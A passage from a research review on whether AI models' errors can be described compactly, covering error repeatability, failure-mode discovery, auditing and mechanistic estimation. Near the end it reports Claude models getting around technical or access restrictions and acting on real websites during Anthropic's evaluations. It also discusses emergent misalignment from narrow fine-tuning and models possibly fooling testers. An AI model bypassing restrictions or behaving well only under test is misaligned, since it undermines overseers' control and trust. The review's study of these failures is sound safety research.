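The chance is above 50% for all 18 models. A second attempt must fail at least as often as three attempts in a row all fail, so the pass-or-fail version of error-incoherence is below 0.5 for every model and around 0.05 or less for GPT-6.2 Astra. Most failures on these questions would therefore happen again. This is compatible with the findings on long reasoning, because the questions are short and GPT-6.2 Astra used only about 200 reasoning tokens on each. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one of several slightly older models had failed, which may favor errors that repeat.

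Wrong answers often match exactly, too. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow colored paths through pictures and give sequences of eight colors. It reports that when two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model (46.5% for GPT-5.4). Random mistakes would almost never match, because there are so many possible sequences.

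*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at errors that models made with high confidence. In models with alignment training, 68.4% of these errors were rigid, meaning that the same invented name or other entity came back when the researchers sampled ten more answers. Confident errors are the most likely to repeat, so this figure doesn't apply to errors in general.

There is less evidence on longer tasks. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) ran each software repair three times. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 16 repairs, and GPT 5 did so on 14. The study counted 70 failures for Claude and 91 for GPT 5, which suggests that many failures on coding tasks also repeat.

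### Random answers and complicated errors

Error-incoherence and description length measure different things. A model that answers every yes/no question by flipping a fair coin has an error-incoherence of 0.5, yet "it flips a coin" completely describes how it behaves. A log of 1,000 answers would take about 1,000 bits, but those bits would record only how the coin landed.

By contrast, the model in the earlier example, with 50 scattered errors in 1,000 inputs, has an error-incoherence of 0 if it always gives the same answer to the same input, but identifying which inputs it gets wrong still takes 282 bits.

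A software setting can change error-incoherence without changing the model's weights. If the software always picks the most likely token, repeated answers to a prompt become identical, apart from rounding effects, and error-incoherence falls to 0, but the questions the model gets wrong may still be just as hard to summarize.

When a model samples its answers, a full description has to include the probability of each answer to each question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well independent draws from such probabilities reproduce real models' answers. They used some batches of a model's answers to estimate the relative probability of each wrong answer to a question, simulated independent draws, and compared the results with a batch they had left out.

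For five open models, the dice reproduced nearly all of the agreement among samples when the most common answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% of it on GPQA and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics, though its answers were sampled differently. At least for the open models, the dice seem to be nearly all that is needed to describe this agreement.

A model's chances of error on a set of questions can still take many bits to describe. If we round each chance to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible values, so recording one takes up to about 3.5 bits. If the model is always right or always wrong on a question, recording which takes at most 1 bit. The hypothesis is about whether a short rule can generate these values for new questions. Hägele and colleagues did not look for such a rule, so their study is not evidence that errors lack a short description.

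If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, nobody can predict with better than 60% accuracy whether a particular answer will be right, even with the model's weights, unless they also know the random choices made in sampling that answer. The link between reasoning length and how often errors repeat is a short, readable partial summary of the errors, since it identifies the questions on which they are least likely to repeat.

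Studies that slightly change the question are more informative about patterns across inputs. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions in families of four, changing details such as names or layout but keeping the task the same. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of families with any failure had failures on only one version. Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of getting four attempts right on all four versions averaged 80.5%, barely above the 77.4% expected if failures on different versions were unrelated.

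In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Models failed that version in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three versions had only 11 failures combined. A failure can therefore be highly repeatable on one question and rare on very similar ones, as expected under the hypothesis. This is only modest support, because the study did not report a systematic search for a feature that distinguishes the difficult versions.

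Other tasks show clearer patterns. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. Models that answered a question wrongly with the first set were 3 to 10.7 times as likely to answer it wrongly with the second, depending on the model, which suggests that they were repeating a mistaken line of reasoning.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, although the model may still solve many of the versions with that fraction. Taking a majority vote over more answers removed many of the random errors, and the remaining errors were even more concentrated on particular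 values.

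## Failures that have been described in a sentence or a rule

The sentence "It fails when the fraction of blue balls is 2/7" describes most of one model's mistakes on the juggling problem, and readers can use it to predict new ones. Researchers have tested whether descriptions like this exist for the errors of image classifiers, language models and AI agents. A good description has to cover a large share of the errors, and the model has to fail often on new inputs that fit it.

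### Drifting toward a constant answer

A model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs would be simplest to describe if it gave the same answer to all of them. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that many networks move in this direction. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the outputs came to the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

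For a network that predicts a number and trains on squared error, the constant is the average of the training labels. For a classifier, it is each class's share of the training labels, so a classifier with ten equally common classes gives each one a probability of 10%.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches, blurred faces, furniture drawn as clip art and skin photographs from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. This held for three kinds of loss, and for both transformers and convolutional networks (a common design for images).

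The weights in each layer of a trained network respond strongly to only a few patterns, mostly ones that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mainly from the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the optimal constant solution.

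They also proved a version of this for simplified ReLU networks with two classes, where the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. This bias matches the optimal constant only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial inputs are images altered slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error. A classifier's outputs were farther from the constant on adversarial images of digits than on ordinary images, and the internal signal was stronger. The mechanism probably would not help with a cow in a desert either, because the sand matches a pattern the classifier already responds to.

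Another exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates toward the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away, and the noisier the picture, the older the estimate. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the failure doesn't follow the general rule but can still be described in one sentence.

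How fully a constant describes a model's errors depends on the kind of output. Suppose a network's training faces have an average age of 35, and it answers 35 for every badly blurred face. Its error is then 35 minus the person's true age, so the constant describes the errors completely. A classifier with ten equally common classes may give each class a probability close to 10%, but it still picks the highest, and which one is highest depends on small differences that the constant doesn't cover. We can predict that the classifier will be unsure, but not which wrong label it will choose.

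This is still enough to be useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one −4 and declining to answer 0. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is (1 − 9 × 4) / 10, or −3.5, so a network that predicts the average reward for each action will decline. These networks declined more often on less familiar images. Standard classifiers, which were trained without that option, almost never declined.

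Other work has narrowed the claim. Rocha and colleagues accept that the drift is real, and they predict growing errors only for networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalization layers. Their network that computed x², whose answers kept rising along a straight line, is one of these. They also warn that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than an absurdly large answer, because people are less likely to suspect it. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a theory of very wide networks to argue that even one normalization layer keeps predictions stable far from the data, though a stable prediction need not be the training average.

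*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) gives contrary evidence from a toy problem, in which networks that differed only in their random seed made different predictions outside their training data. Adding a little noise to the training inputs made the predictions much more consistent. Kang and colleagues make their claim only for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and say they can't yet predict when the drift will occur. Their results are also averages over whole test sets, so a network could still be confidently wrong on individual images.

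### Finding groups of errors and naming them

A failure mode is a group of inputs that share a feature and on which a model does much worse than usual. Most automated methods for finding failure modes collect the inputs a model got wrong, sort them into groups and describe each group. The descriptions then need testing on new inputs.

A method called DOMINO uses a vision-language model, a network that represents images and text as points in the same space, with matching pairs close together. DOMINO looks for clusters of difficult images in this space and then finds a phrase close to each cluster.

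The phrases can be strange. When *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2024) ran DOMINO on a classifier of animal photographs, the descriptions of difficult fox pictures included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". One reason is that nearby points don't always share features a person would name. In a collection of celebrity portraits, two pictures with at least five attributes in common were farther apart than two random pictures 34% of the time.

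PRIME works in the opposite order, starting with a separate model that tags every image with words such as "grass", "zoo" or "night". It then tries combinations of up to four tags within each class and keeps those where accuracy is much lower. In the main experiment, a combination had to apply to at least 30 images, and accuracy on those images had to be at least 30 percentage points lower. Dropping any one tag also had to leave an easier group of images.

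On 88,400 photographs in 17 animal classes, this search took less than five minutes and found 132 failure modes. One was a black ape hanging from a branch. The classifier correctly classified 86% of all ape pictures but only 42% of those with all three tags.

A set of 100 tags can form 161,700 combinations of three, so some small groups will look difficult by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested the combinations on new images. About 86% of the failure modes still lowered accuracy by at least 25 points. For apes, accuracy on new images was 41% with all three tags, about 55% with any two and about 70% with any one. The researchers also used an image generator to make pictures from some of the descriptions, and the classifier did worse on these than on pictures made from descriptions of easy groups.

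These descriptions are readable and predict failures on new inputs, but each one predicts only a higher error rate. Someone who knows that the classifier gets 42% of black apes on branches right can do little better than guess whether it will get the next one right. The one-line rules that fit some of the bracket classifiers were much stronger because they predicted nearly every answer.

We can also express this point in bits. If we know only the accuracy for apes in general, recording which pictures of black apes on branches the classifier gets wrong takes about 1.75 bits per picture. Knowing the accuracy for this group reduces that by a little under half, to 0.98 bits. Specifying the group by choosing three tags out of 100 takes about 17 bits, so doing this shortens the total record only if the group has at least about 23 pictures, or slightly more if we count the bits for stating the new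 accuracy.

### Descriptions that are true but beside the point

A sentence can accurately describe a group of images that a model fails on without explaining why they are difficult. *What could go wrong?* tries to avoid this by comparing each cluster of difficult images with the most similar cluster of easy ones. The method starts with a fixed list of sentences, such as "an image taken at night", and looks for those that fit the difficult cluster better than the easy one. Such a sentence counts as a failure description only if the model's average performance on all images that the sentence fits is below the overall average by a set margin.

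One test used a model that labels the parts of street scenes, such as road, cars and pedestrians. Its training pictures came from clear days, and the test pictures included night, fog, rain and snow. Night was one of the conditions that lowered performance, but all three versions of the comparison method missed it because the nearest easy clusters also contained night pictures. A simpler method that only described each difficult cluster found it. All the methods also chose fog, which did not lower performance enough to count.

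The list of sentences matters too. A list written by a language model contained many near-duplicates, including several flowery ways of saying that a picture was taken at night. A much shorter list named mainly objects and couldn't describe the clusters in enough detail.

The researchers got very poor results when they treated all the difficult street scenes as one group. These failures have no single common description, so a summary has to be a list. In an experiment with everyday photographs, even a person would struggle to say what the images in some clusters had in common beyond the object they showed. This fits the hypothesis in the readable sense, though grouping the same errors differently might have produced clusters that are easier to name.

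### The share of errors that descriptions cover

Neither study reports what share of a model's errors its descriptions cover. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that coverage matters but set it aside because it depends on the dataset and on settings such as the minimum group size.

The most extensive attempt to account for every error is *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023). They used a program to sort the errors of 962 image classifiers into categories. The program first identifies correct answers that were marked wrong. Many photographs show several objects but have only one official label, so the answer "barn" for a picture of an ox beside a barn is marked wrong if the official label is "ox". Missing labels like this explained up to 60% of a model's apparent errors.

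The program then looks for four kinds of real error:

- The model confuses two similar classes, such as a cornet and a French horn.
- The picture shows something that isn't among the 1,000 classes, and the model names the closest class.
- The object is an unusual example of its kind.
- The model names something that often appears alongside the objects in the picture but isn't there, such as skis in a picture of a ski mask and mountains.

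Errors that fit none of these categories remain unexplained. The unexplained share varied widely between models and was larger for manufactured objects than for living things. It fell as accuracy rose, especially among models above about 93% accuracy. Confusion between similar classes alone accounted for up to 88% of a model's errors on living things, but at most 50% on manufactured objects.

A panel of experts had already sorted 378 errors by one large model into the same four categories by hand. The program left 62 of them (16.4%) unexplained, and for the rest it chose the same category as the experts 73% of the time. The 16.4% doesn't apply to models in general, and it measures how often the program failed to find an explanation that people had found.

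The program can't predict which pictures a model will get wrong, because it needs the model's answer, and usually the correct one, before it can assign a category. It can also assign a category too readily. It attributes an error to a misleading association if the two classes appeared together in at least two other pictures, without testing whether the association caused the mistake.

The categories shorten the description of the wrong answers. Without them, a wrong answer could be any of 999 classes, which takes about 10 bits to specify. If we know that the model chose a similar class from the same group of seven as the correct one, six wrong answers are possible, and specifying one takes about 2.6 bits. This is evidence against the hypothesis when applied to which wrong answer the model gives, but not when applied to which inputs it gets wrong. The evidence also comes from ordinary test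 photographs rather than unfamiliar inputs.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Researchers had earlier tried to reduce overreliance, which means trusting a model on questions it is likely to get wrong, by teaching people from written descriptions of the model's mistakes. The descriptions covered weaknesses of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 language model, but people who then answered exam questions with the model's help did no better than before. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigates three possible reasons: the model's errors might have no pattern, the software used to find patterns might miss them, or people might not be able to use them.

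To check whether the errors followed patterns, they grouped the questions by labels that people had already given them, such as the school subject or the skill required. They kept every group in which the model got at least a third of the questions wrong, and calculated the share of all errors that fell in those groups.

| Model and questions | Groups that met the standard | Share of all errors |
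|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, exam questions in mathematics | All 5 subjects | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, exam questions on health | 2 subjects | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school mathematics problems | 5 skills | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics problems | 1 skill | 11.2% |

The table shows patterns in the errors, but it also shows why coverage alone is a poor measure. The first row covers every error only because the model was bad at all five subjects, so the rule "don't use it for mathematics" also excludes every question the model would have answered correctly. For GPT-4o, the stronger model, almost 89% of errors fell outside the one skill that met the standard. Other groupings might have covered more of them, since Stringham and colleagues tested only existing labels.

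They then checked whether software could find these patterns without seeing the labels. A second language model rated how well each generated description matched a known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had missed and asked what they had in common. Without extra information about the model's reasoning, this method scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The clustering method from the earlier project never scored above 3.25. A description rated 3 often leaves out something important, so the earlier teaching may have failed partly because the method didn't identify the patterns well. The scores measure how well a method finds the known patterns, but they don't drop when it also reports false ones.

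Finally, Stringham and colleagues repeated the teaching with 20 people. They asked the participants to judge whether the model could be trusted on each question, rather than measuring how many questions people got right with its help. The two can differ, because someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still not know the answer.

Judgments improved for 18 of the 20 participants, and the average gain was large by the usual statistical standard. People can therefore use written failure patterns, even the imperfect ones this study reused from the earlier project. But participants judged the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and there was no untaught group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again. The study also had no group that knew only the model's error rate.

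Teaching made some judgments worse. The share of correct judgments fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts. Stringham and colleagues found that people had applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit. For instance, a model may be bad at "questions that need several steps", but two readers can disagree about which questions those are. The description is then incomplete, because readers also need their own judgment to apply it.

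### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

Some failures can be described compactly in terms of the network's internals. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code or giving reckless financial advice, makes a language model misbehave on unrelated tasks. Although these tasks are outside the distribution of the new training data, much of the model's behavior on them resembles a single change of character.

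*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, describes training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. After the training, the share of the model's answers that counted as misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%.

Some directions in a network's internal state correspond to recognizable traits, such as honesty. Steering means adding a multiple of one direction to the state as the model runs. The researchers found an honesty direction in the original model and used it to steer the retrained one. This cut the misaligned share to 24.2% with one version of the method and 20.8% with another. On a separate test of honesty, the steered model did better than the original model.

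Other researchers have looked for directions that represent a persona, a type of character the model can imitate. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tests whether such a direction causes misbehavior by adding it to a normal model to see whether misbehavior appears, and subtracting it from a misaligned model to see whether the misbehavior fades. The study does this in three model families and keeps the steering weak enough that no more than 10% of answers become incoherent.

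*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt taught a model a narrow coding skill using low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts training to a small set of adjustments. Broad misalignment normally reached 4.75%. When they removed a persona direction from the model's internal state throughout training, misalignment reached only 1.6%, and the model still learned the skill. Removing a random direction of the same size had little effect (4.4%). In this experiment, the one persona direction accounted for about two thirds of the broad misbehavior.

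The result did not carry over to full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. There, steering the model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while steering in a random direction lowered it. This is plausibly because the weights changed to counteract the steering, and those changes remained after the steering stopped. Steering away also differs from removal, because it can drive the persona's value far below zero instead of setting it to zero. The study concludes that removing the direction is not a general remedy, since the persona may be only one part of how a model learns to misbehave.

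Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of misbehavior on unfamiliar inputs that has a compact description. One such description is a direction in the model's activations, which in Llama-3.3-70B is a list of 8,192 numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's size. Another is the sentence "It acts like a bad character," which people can read and use to predict misbehavior on topics that the fine-tuning never covered.

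The direction describes only how the retrained model differs from the original, so reproducing an answer still requires the original's weights. The difference may be compact because the original model could already imitate such a character, and the new training only made it do so more often. An error in a long calculation, such as a wrong digit in a 100-digit sum, may not come from a trait the model already had. Individual answers are also hard to predict from the persona. If 40.7% of answers are misaligned and we know nothing else, recording which ones takes almost a full bit per answer.

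### Naming the kind of failure but not the occasion

Companies that run AI agents also describe what goes wrong. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, reviews unintended actions by its Claude models. It sorts the cases into four categories, which broadly involve getting around technical or access restrictions and taking actions on real websites that Claude should not have taken. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

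The categories are short and readable, and they can help an engineer decide what to search for in records of Claude's past actions. But they don't identify which future tasks will lead to such actions. Claude presumably meets restrictions in many tasks, and "works around a restriction" doesn't separate the tasks where it does so from those where it stops or asks for help. A description that separated them would have to include the task features that make the difference, if there are any that a person could recognize.

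A company can act on a summary like this even if it can't predict individual cases. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This keeps Claude away from real websites during those tests, no matter which task would have led to trouble, but it doesn't cover the company's everyday internal use of Claude.

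## Predicting and auditing how a model will misbehave

Suppose a company has a model that reads invoices and pays them, and it asks an auditor whether the model is safe to use. The auditor could report four things about the model's mistakes:

- The rate: it pays the wrong amount on 2% of invoices.
- The conditions: it usually goes wrong when an invoice has a comma as the decimal mark, as in 43,10.
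- The kind: it pays a hundred times too much.
- The exact output: it will pay 4,310 on invoice 817.

How much a missing short description costs the company depends on which of these it needs.

An auditor can estimate how often a common failure occurs without being able to describe the errors. If the auditor tests 1,000 invoices picked at random and the model gets 20 wrong, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%, whether or not the errors follow a pattern. Rare failures are harder to measure because they require many more tests. If N random tests produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/N, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A measured rate also applies only to invoices like those in the test. If the company starts trading in a country with a different invoice format, the auditor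 needs either a new sample or some understanding of what causes the errors.

Without a description of the conditions under which the model makes errors, the company can't tell which invoices to pass to an employee, so it has to check all of them or accept the errors. Software can do the sorting, so a description that a computer can apply quickly would work as well here as one that people can read.

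Losses are hard to estimate without knowing what kind of error a model makes, since a model that overpays by 1% and one that overpays a hundredfold can have the same error rate. A cap on payments would limit losses in either case.

Anyone with the weights (and any random choices used in sampling) can find the model's exact output on invoice 817 by running it, without a short description of its behavior. This is easy when a test run doesn't issue a real payment. It doesn't help with invoices that nobody has written yet, or with an agent whose test run could itself do damage.

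### Deducing a failure rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to turn up in tests, using mechanistic estimates, which are deduced from a model's weights and not from sampled outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an estimator that starts with an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, then checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator puts it at 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, because nothing it has found in the network's structure suggests that the unchecked inputs behave like the checked ones.

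An auditor may have reason not to generalize from even 100 identical results. ARC points out that training optimizes a model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps even to fool them, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence about behavior elsewhere.

Understanding a network's structure could help most in predicting rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. If each has a probability of one in a million and the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Measuring that directly would take about 10^18 runs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. But if the explanation is wrong and the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

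ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Only an algorithm has to use the explanation, so ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An auditor could therefore use this approach to estimate how often a model fails even if, as hypothesized, its failures have no short or readable description. The estimate wouldn't necessarily identify the conditions under which those failures occur.

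### Counting the bits an explanation leaves over

ARC judges explanations by surprise accounting, which adds the bits in the explanation to the bits that remain unexplained. This resembles the two-part code in Grünwald's account of description length, except that the thing to explain is usually one fact about a network, such as its high accuracy, rather than a full list of its answers.

The worked example in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise.

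| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91 | 107 |
| The bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate reduces the surprise from 1 bit per input to log2(1/0.75), or about 0.42. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes almost as many bits as it saves. The pattern becomes worth describing once someone also notices that every AND in the top half corresponds to an OR in the bottom half. Together, these patterns mean the two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them must be true.

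The person who built the circuit chose the top half at random and made the bottom half its negation, so there is no reason to expect an explanation shorter than 23 bits. In general, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior, and the explanation is complete if the two match.

### Networks that find the second-largest number

ARC has published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, to test whether anyone can fully explain a network. The networks ARC has studied most are recurrent, use ReLU units, and report the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

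| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a hand-built version | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Complete, in about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with more units) | Partial |

With only two numbers, x and y, the second-largest is the smaller one. In the hand-built version, every weight is 1 or −1. After the network has read both numbers, one unit holds y − x if that is positive, and the other holds x − y if that is positive. Whichever unit is active gives the answer.

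The trained network does almost the same thing, but it weights the two numbers slightly differently. If we plot each pair (x, y) as a point, the correct boundary between the two answers is the diagonal line x = y. The network's boundary is slightly tilted, and all its errors lie in the thin wedge between the two lines. ARC calculated from the weights that this wedge covers about one in 13,000 of all directions from the origin, very close to the measured error rate. Getting the same precision from testing would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

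This explains the errors as well as the accuracy. The wedge is so thin that the network can be wrong only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.1%, which is a short, readable description of its errors. The 40 bits are also far fewer than the 320 bits needed to store ten 32-bit weights.

For the smallest network, ARC could check each region in which the output is a linear formula. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this soon becomes impractical. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately, and its estimate of the accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling.

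The 432-weight network has 16 hidden units, and ARC has worked out what some of them do. One unit holds the largest number before the latest one (or 0, if all were negative), and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far. Other units track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but it needs 22 hidden units. Nobody has used the partial explanation of the trained network to estimate its accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and ARC would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

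### Whether the flaws are the hard part

The trained 10-weight network's only flaw is a slightly tilted line, which is clearly not what makes the network hard to explain. So although the hand-built networks are both more accurate and easier to understand, the trained networks' flaws don't necessarily account for the difficulty of explaining them.

The evidence on the 432-weight network is mixed. Someone who took up ARC's challenge found that its accuracy rose to 100% when they zeroed all but the two largest input numbers. The errors therefore seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers, which supports blaming the network's flaws. However, even with no errors left to explain, the analysis needed a different matrix for each of the 90 possible arrangements of the two largest numbers. The process behind the correct answers is therefore complicated too. "It finds the second-largest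 number" describes those answers but not how the network gets them.

This network would be a good test of the description-length hypothesis. Its weights take up about 13,800 bits at 32 bits each, and the correct rule fits in a line of code. If its errors are scattered at a rate of 4.7%, a plain list of where they occur becomes longer than the weights after about 50,000 inputs, which a laptop could run in seconds. Nobody has published a search for a shorter program that predicts the errors.

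### Why guarantees come out long or loose

An auditor might want to prove that a model's accuracy is above some level, rather than estimate it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

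The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this account of the networks to different degrees. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it.

| Type of proof | Computation | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | 2^47 operations | 99.92% |
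| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2^25 operations | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of how the network works | 2^21 operations | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. Some of the other short proofs guarantee an accuracy of almost zero.

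The guarantee gets worse because the simple explanation isn't exact. In the part of the network that sets attention, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest looks like noise and rarely affects the answer, but a proof has to cover the worst it could do. Suppose an output depends on the sum of 10,000 errors, each either 0.01 or -0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the sum is typically about 1 in size. If a proof can't rule out all the signs being the same, it has to allow for a sum of 100.

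These allowances multiply when components run in sequence. Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

This problem affects descriptions of success as well as failure. The networks are almost always right and how they work can be explained in one sentence, yet nobody has found a proof of their accuracy that is both short and tight. The difficulty comes from the leftover noise, as the hypothesis would suggest, but here the noise causes few errors. The bound does at least measure how much an explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method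 produced them.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC supported this work but concluded that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks, because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although we would expect this if the digits follow no pattern. ARC proposes accepting estimates based on this kind of reasoning. An estimate would assume that the unexplained parts of a network are unrelated to one another, and would be revised if someone pointed out a connection. In the example with 10,000 small errors, this assumption gives a total of about 1 instead of 100.

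When ARC applied this approach to the same kind of network that finds the largest of several numbers, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were. But unlike those bounds, the estimates are not guaranteed. If the small errors are all in the same direction for some undiscovered reason, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100.

That is a serious weakness if a model's structure can be deliberately hidden. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. ARC accepts that analyzing finished weights would be hopeless in such a case, and it plans to record structure as training creates it. This record might be a series of programs that reproduce the network, each longer than the last but faster to run. Nobody has yet made this work on a realistic trained network.

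The same essay points out that although a random string can't be compressed, "it's random" covers everything important about it. This limits how much the hypothesis matters to auditors. If a model's errors are scattered and equally serious, an auditor who knows their rate may not need to know anything else, however long the full record is. The hard part is being sure that the errors have no pattern that matters, such as a phrase that always triggers them.

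### Rare failures in networks with random weights

The strongest results for mechanistic estimates come from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feedforward networks with random weights and with inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. Its method starts with statistics that describe all the inputs together, such as averages, variances and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. The last layer's statistics give an estimate of the average output. Tracking more detailed statistics makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

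In networks with 256 units per layer, and with the same amount of computation, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when there were four. With eight, sampling was better than the most detailed version.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, as a stand-in for a rare failure. They limited computation to the equivalent of about 5,700 test runs. For events rarer than one in 5,700, sampling with that much computation does worse than guessing that the event never happens. The new method was still accurate to within about 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000.

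*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives a more extreme example of what testing can miss. It describes networks that output 0 on almost every input, and the number of random tests needed to find an exception grows exponentially with the length of the input. A procedure that reads a few weights can detect in constant time that these networks don't always output 0. The paper proves that such networks exist but doesn't show that training produces them.

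It is not clear how far these methods will extend to trained networks such as the 432-weight network, which is also recurrent. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that use a model's internals also beat simple sampling in the group's earlier work, before it turned to simpler networks with random weights. But when Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the method is reliable only for random weights. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder even when their weights are random, because reusing the same weights at every step can create structure.

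### Forecasts that don't describe the failures

Some methods predict how badly a network will do without explaining its mistakes. Li and colleagues, for example, used attention patterns to predict which rule a bracket classifier would follow on unfamiliar strings. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues compare this approach to medicine, where a blood marker can warn of a disease before anyone understands its mechanism.

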